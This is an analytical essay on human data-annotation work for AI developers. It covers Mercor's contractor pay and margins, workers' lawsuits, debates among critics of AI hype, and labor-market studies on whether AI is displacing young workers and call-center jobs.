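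Foody writes that Mercor has "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI. If five million people had shared the $410 million, each would have received about $82 for half a year. The figure Mercor gave for *You Could Be Next* is more useful: around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Gray and Suri found a similar gap at Amara.

Mercor expects to pay out a smaller share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56 percent by 2030. Direct costs would fall from 67 cents of each dollar of revenue to 44. If contractors' pay fell in proportion, revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay the same. Mercor could easily grow faster than that, since its annualized revenue had already reached $2 billion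 by June. But even by the company's own optimistic forecast, human work would grow more slowly than sales.

The forecast also puts model builders' share of revenue below a third by 2030, as start-ups and large companies pay to adapt models to their own needs. Something similar was already happening on a small scale in 2024. The smart-mattress company Eight Sleep wanted its beds to detect snoring, but existing models struggled, so it hired the vendor Centaur AI, which enlisted more than 50,000 people to label snores. This is close to what Dzieza predicted about edge cases in 2023. It was also simple annotation, the kind of work that the move to rubrics might have seemed to replace.

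### Professionals on call

For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, many of them professionals who believed that AI had already taken their previous jobs. One, whom he calls Katya, had moved from freelance journalism to content marketing and found that AI had automated much of the work. Mercor hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed the job, and it paid very well. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment when Mercor paused the project, two days after she started. It canceled the project a few days later.

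Katya's second project was rating chatbot conversations. Tasks arrived at unpredictable times and hundreds of people rushed to claim them, so she began leaving the dinner table whenever her phone made a noise. Her third project was almost the same as the first, but she also had to stump the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

Much of this instability comes from the way developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists. It pauses the order while it tests the first batch, and then it may want data only from organic chemists, or from biologists, or no more data at all. A senior employee at one vendor told Dzieza that customers tell the vendors little, too. Katya could lose her work in a month when the developer was spending more than ever.

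Lindsay, an illustrator in her fifties, had lost 85 percent of her usual work within a year. She joined about 5,000 people who were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project early and invited them to a new one called Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to described pay falling and deadlines tightening as a project went on. Some switched off their time-tracking software and worked for free so they would not appear slow. A retail expert whose time per task had been cut from eight hours to three and a half asked ChatGPT to help her write stumpers, though the vendors forbid this.

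A pay cut of 24 percent for an unchanged job could mean that more people wanted the work, rather than that AI had learned to do it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. If AI is reducing the number of jobs in some professions, it may also be supplying the vendors with cheaper workers.

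Some workers do well, including a playwright Dzieza met who was making $10,000 a month. As in 2023, his interviewees were not a random sample, and unhappy workers may have been more willing to talk. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told him that project-based contract work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Her statement describes the contracts fairly, but it doesn't explain why pay for the same tagging job suddenly dropped by $5 an hour.

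### The lawsuits and the weavers

American employment law gives employees a minimum wage and overtime pay, while independent contractors generally get neither. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months, accusing it of treating them as contractors while exercising "extraordinary control" over their work. Surge and Scale had faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. The distinction mattered on Project Nova, which paid $16 an hour, less than the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could stay at the lower rate.

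Even if the workers win, their jobs might not be secure. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, a law firm suing Mercor, compares the vendors to Uber and Lyft a decade ago but thinks data workers are easier to replace. Uber drivers have to be in the same city as their passengers, but a vendor can recruit data workers in another place where people accept lower pay.

Daron Acemoglu, one of the two economists who developed the framework of displaced and new tasks, compared these professionals to weavers, who were self-employed artisans and controlled their own time before the industrial revolution. Weaving machines forced them into factories, where they worked longer hours for less money under close supervision, until unions and regulation set limits. The comparison is about workers' power more than the number of jobs, and data workers may have less power than the factory workers did. Factory workers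 could meet and compare wages. Mercor's contractors sign confidentiality agreements that can stop them from describing their experience to the next employer, and when Nova began they could no longer send one another direct messages. Acemoglu suggests union-like organizations that would bargain over the price of data, so that companies can't pit sellers against one another.

### Running out of skills to sell

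A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had spent a year writing rubrics for questions that models could not answer. Late in 2025, such questions became hard to find. The model located the right papers however obscure the theory or Indigenous language he chose. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week but now struggled to finish one, and the others on the project had the same trouble. Then the project ended. When he looked for another, vendors wanted medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. He had been out of work for five months when Dzieza wrote about him.

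The linguist's case is better evidence of automation than Joe's was in 2023, because he saw the model overtake him from one week to the next. The client may also have had all the linguistic data it wanted, but the result for him was the same.

Dzieza draws a more cautious conclusion from such cases than he did in 2023. He writes that the number of people doing data work "may continue to rise", but that each gig lasts only until the machines can mimic it. Expertise takes years to acquire, so workers will eventually "run out of skills to sell". He had already said in 2023 that particular tasks end. In 2026 he adds that a person may have no other task to move to afterward. Someone who labeled cars could learn to label clothes in an afternoon, but a linguist can't become a doctor in time for the next project.

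This is a problem for the claim that the work will last. If each specialist's knowledge is eventually used up, total demand can last only if developers keep finding new specialists or the old fields keep changing. Foody says the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated a model. Those could keep vendors busy for years, but the list is finite. Mercor's customer-support team handles the tickets its AI agent can't resolve, then updates the rubrics so the agent can answer them next time. Unless customers keep raising new problems, the team's work will shrink.

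Whether the work lasts depends largely on how well models generalize, meaning how far training on one task improves them at others. If a model trained on accounting could also do taxes, it would need no tax rubrics. Foody told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning has "a limited generalization radius", so developers have to buy data for everything they want a model to do well. He sells that data, and models have improved a great deal since he said this. His customers' spending is better evidence than his opinion, because developers would have little reason to pay Mercor more if their models no longer needed human data. The spending shows that they needed a lot of it in 2026, but not how much they will need in 2030.

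### AI-generated data and feedback

Developers have been looking for substitutes for human raters for years. In December 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. The model's judgments replaced human ratings of harmfulness, though people still rated helpfulness. Some researchers think training environments could go further and replace human feedback in certain settings, since a model can learn from whether it completed the task. Mercor evidently takes the possibility seriously, because in July 2026 it announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that builds such environments.

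Dzieza doubts that AI can supply its own training data mainly because of "model collapse", the gradual deterioration of models trained on the output of other models. This is a real risk when developers reuse such output carelessly, but it doesn't rule out generated data that they filter, check or mix with human work. Nvidia uses both generated and human data. The Chinese finance site JRJ (2026), in *Data Annotation Company Mercor's Valuation Soars to $20 Billion*, reported in August that Nvidia had paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter for data from experts in law, finance and science. Nvidia was still relying heavily on AI-generated data to train its Nemotron models. Synthetic data had not stopped Nvidia from buying more human expertise, though it may well have reduced the amount Nvidia needed.

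### Work that no vendor sells

Dzieza's May 2026 feature on AI-written research papers concerns reviewers rather than annotators. As the papers get better, reviewers have more checking to do, and much of that work is unpaid. A reviewer can reject gibberish in a minute, but a competent-looking paper with one false result may take days. Chatbots' fluent falsehoods raised the same problem, but developers paid experts to catch them because the corrections improved their product. Journal reviewers may do equally skilled work on AI's output without anyone hiring them, and that work doesn't show up in any vendor's revenue.

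## Critiques of AI hype and the evidence on jobs

Years before AI-written papers began to burden reviewers, the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor wrote about unpaid work that passes for automation. *The Automation Charade* (2018), her essay for the technology magazine Logic, describes the ordering kiosks that McDonald's introduced after fast-food workers went on strike for higher pay. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of the company, presented the kiosks as proof that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate jobs. Taylor noticed that little of the restaurant in McDonald's promotional video was automated. Customers entered their own orders for free, while employees stood nearby and carried meals to the tables.

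She named this "fauxtomation", which Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* explains as a process that hides people's work so that machines seem cleverer than they are. Other critics have since used hidden labor to attack AI hype, meaning claims about AI's autonomy or powers that go beyond the evidence. They tend to argue that companies conceal the labor, that their systems are therefore less capable than advertised, and that talk of mass job loss is therefore marketing. These claims should be judged separately. Rensi oversold the kiosks, for example, but a cashier can still lose her job to customers who do the ordering themselves.

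### The critics and their disagreements

Williams, Miceli and Gebru (2022) argue in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* that talk of sentient machines distracts the public from the "millions of underpaid workers" behind AI, some of whom earn as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. All three were at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. Milagros Miceli told Dzieza about the industry's confusing instructions, and Adrienne Williams used to deliver packages for Amazon. Their article also covers warehouse workers and delivery drivers, so "millions" is not an estimate of the number of taskers.

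They want researchers and journalists to support workers who organize across borders. They say machines that could do everything people do are "far from reality", but they warn that Amazon's warehouse workers and drivers are supplying data for systems that may one day replace them.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, are more dismissive of the technology. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) call "AI" a marketing term for a mixture of technologies with little in common. They argue that when companies sell photo software and a chatbot under the same name, each makes the other look more intelligent. They accept some well-tested uses, such as software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look. But they regard chatbots as a parlor trick, because people who read fluent text can't help imagining a mind behind it.

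Bender and Hanna's position on jobs is less clear. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, they write that "AI is not going to take your job" but will make it a lot worse. But they also say that image and text generators have drastically reduced opportunities for graphic designers, video game artists and journalists. Some of these people return at a fraction of their old pay to fix what the software produces. Hollywood writers feared something similar when they went on strike in 2023, since a studio could have a chatbot write the first draft and pay them the lower rate for a rewrite. Bender and Hanna evidently mean that AI can't do the job properly, but that employers will cut the job anyway.

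Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a skeptical argument about AI that does not rely on hidden labor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy greatly but over decades. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

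They do not dispute that AI's capabilities will keep increasing indefinitely, and they do not dismiss chatbots as a parlor trick. They also acknowledge that copywriters and translators have suffered substantial job losses. They expect people in most occupations to spend more time specifying what AI should do, monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong.

That prediction resembles Dzieza's claim that AI will keep needing human annotators, but it concerns different workers. The person monitoring the AI might be a salaried accountant or a factory technician with no connection to a data vendor, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even if annotation disappeared.

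### How companies conceal the labor

Critics have documented some blatant cases of companies hiding human work. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) cites research on supposedly AI-powered security cameras whose "algorithm" was a group of workers in Madagascar who watched the video feeds day and night and reported anything unusual. Williams and Miceli attribute such arrangements to business design rather than flawed technology.

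It is much less clear how common it is for people to pose as AI. Both DAIR articles cite a survey by the London investment firm MMC Ventures, which found no meaningful use of AI at 40 percent of 2,830 European start-ups that called themselves AI companies. Williams and Miceli treat the figure as evidence that the practice is prevalent. But a start-up that doesn't use AI may be running ordinary software, so the survey is poor evidence of hidden labor, though it is good evidence of false advertising. It also predates ChatGPT, and a start-up can now rent a capable model for much less than it would cost to employ people to imitate one.

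The large AI developers have real models but hide the people who help train them. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher quoted in a magazine article that the AI Now Institute excerpted, thinks companies play down human feedback to preserve a "Wizard of Oz effect". Dzieza's industry sources attributed the concealment to commercial secrecy. Both explanations could be true. Dzieza plainly agrees with the critics that the companies conceal the labor.

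### Whether hidden labor means weak systems

If a person in Madagascar is watching the video, the camera is less autonomous than its maker claims. Taylor's essay makes a similar point about social media, where feeds look clean because moderators have spent the day looking at beheadings and animal torture. In such cases, hidden labor does show that the system is weaker than it appears, because the product would stop working, or work much worse, without the workers.

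Most annotation is different because people do it before the product goes on sale. Once a model has learned from their labels, it can classify new pictures without those people's help. Williams and colleagues give an example in their history of the field. In 2009 researchers released ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures labeled by thousands of poorly paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Three years later, training on those labeled pictures enabled a neural network called AlexNet to beat every other system in a recognition contest by a wide margin.

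Dzieza only partly makes this inference. His 2023 feature used edge cases to argue that AI systems fail more easily than their makers admit, but it also explained how human ratings improve chatbots. Two years later, in *Feeding the machine*, he and Hayden Field reported a more careful argument from Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Kang reasons that if AI generalized as its developers promise, they would need less human data as performance improved, until they could take people "out of the loop entirely". But they were spending more on data than ever, and the improvements were coming from datasets made for increasingly specific uses.

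Kang concludes that AI looks more like a "normal technology" such as the steam engine. Companies would have to buy new data for each task they wanted to automate, then buy more whenever the work changed. He suspects that developers boast about their data centers and say little about their data budgets because heavy spending on human experts undermines the story they tell investors. Companies that sell data have the opposite incentive. The chief executive of one, Turing, predicts that annotation will become the most common job on the planet, with billions of people doing it.

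A good reply to Kang is that human data may be what makes models capable in the first place. Despite her complaints about secrecy, Luccioni called targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the quality of the models available in the GPT-4 era. If expert data works that well, developers have good reason to buy more of it, and heavy spending is not a sign of weakness.

Rising spending doesn't show that models generalize badly either, because developers may be training them in more fields. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on data to train a model in ten fields, and $30 million the next year to train it in 60 more. Its spending has tripled, but the cost per field has fallen from $1 million to $500,000. Kang would need figures on cost per field to support the argument, and AI developers don't publish them. The case of the linguist in Dzieza's 2026 feature could support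 either side. Demand for his rubrics dried up as the model improved, as the developers would predict, but vendors then wanted medical experts and teachers, as Kang would predict.

Even if Kang is right about how models learn, that doesn't settle what they can do, and the critics' examples of their limits are now dated. Models no longer have the trouble with adjectives that Edwin Chen pointed out in GPT-4 in 2023. As late as December 2025, Alex Ratner, who runs the vendor Snorkel AI, told Dzieza and Field that models solved difficult coding puzzles but struggled with ordinary engineering work unless closely supervised.

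METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a newer and harder set of tasks, most of them in software. These models can do substantial skilled work, regardless of who supplied their training data.

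If a model succeeds only half the time, somebody has to check each result. This is relatively easy for the tasks behind METR's 27-hour figure, which have checkable answers. A legal strategy or a marketing plan is much harder to check, although METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The percentage is a poor measure of how many hours people spent, since a one-line instruction and a day of rewriting both count as human involvement. Those people were presumably mostly software engineers, so the figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about monitoring and specification better than Dzieza's about annotators.

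Some reviewers of *The AI Con* made related objections. Raju (2025), in *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, calls the book a valuable intervention but faults its reluctance to recognize genuine advances in machine learning. Luke Munn, a researcher at the University of Queensland whose review appeared on Scroll.in, thinks attacking AI's "intelligence" is a losing strategy because, he argues, a simulation of thinking is enough for many kinds of work. An employer deciding whether to replace a copywriter cares about the copy and its price, and may not care whether the software understood it.

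### Whether talk of job loss is marketing

Bender and Hanna call the promise of replacing labor with AI "highly exaggerated" in a passage reproduced on Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes* page. A review in the design magazine Eye quotes them as saying that executives who threaten to replace their staff with AI are really threatening to replace them with stolen data and the labor of traumatized workers paid a tiny fraction of the salary.

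AI companies gain from predictions of job loss, because software that replaces employees is worth more to a buyer than software that helps them a little. Employers also gain, as Rensi did, when workers believe they are replaceable. These motives are a reason for skepticism, but a self-serving prediction can still come true. In 2023 Dzieza mostly expected jobs to become more tedious, but in his 2026 feature he treats the loss of work by people such as Katya, the content marketer, and Lindsay, the illustrator, as real. Employment data is a better test of how widespread such losses are.

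The clearest sign of trouble is among young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI with their peers, and found employment in the exposed jobs 19 percent lower. A recession that hurt all young workers equally would not create this gap. But a gap can open when employers hire fewer people or when other jobs grow faster, so the finding doesn't mean that 19 percent of these workers were laid off. Something other than AI may also have hit the exposed jobs especially hard, such as the effect of higher interest rates on technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic.

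*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) provides similar evidence from France. It found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while total headcount showed no discernible fall. Employers may therefore be keeping their existing staff and recruiting fewer beginners, or offering beginners temporary contracts instead. The second possibility would support Bender and Hanna's complaint that gig work is replacing stable careers.

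Statistics Canada is more doubtful that AI is responsible. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that the agency compared hiring across jobs with different exposure to AI and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced it. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests a general slump. The Canadian and American findings are compatible, because a slump can reduce hiring everywhere while AI reduces it further in a few occupations.

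Call centers are a good test of the idea that AI is a cover for outsourcing. If companies were only moving the work to poorer countries, the worldwide number of call center jobs would stay about the same. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though the timing alone can't prove that chatbots caused it.

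The Philippines seems to be an exception so far. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026), the country's industry association says its contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call center jobs found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. That fits Bender and Hanna's prediction of worse jobs. A decline of 5.3 percent is also compatible with their claim, in the passage on Goodreads, that AI won't replace people's jobs "in the vast majority of cases".

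None of this amounts to mass unemployment, and the critics are right that claims AI has already caused it are exaggerated. But "AI is not going to take your job" is poor advice for a 22-year-old looking for a first job in an occupation exposed to AI. The data also covers only the past few years, when models improved very quickly, so it is a weak guide to what happens next.

The evidence on jobs is also a poor guide to annotation, because none of the four studies counts taskers. They track jobs or hiring in existing occupations, while most taskers are independent contractors who may work for several vendors or annotate in the evenings after another job. A national study also misses work that crosses borders. If a company in Chicago dismisses a copywriter and a vendor pays someone in Nairobi to rate advertising copy, American statistics can show only the loss. Revelio's figures are global but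 cover call centers, so someone who leaves one to train a customer-service chatbot drops out of the total.

Annotation would be hard to detect even if the statistics did include it. Even if all of the roughly 30,000 people who work on Mercor's platform each week were American, they would make up less than 0.02 percent of the U.S. labor force of roughly 170 million. The studies therefore can't show whether new data work offsets the jobs that AI eliminates. To find out, researchers would need the vendors' records of hours and pay, and would need to know what work each tasker did before and whether they stopped because of AI.
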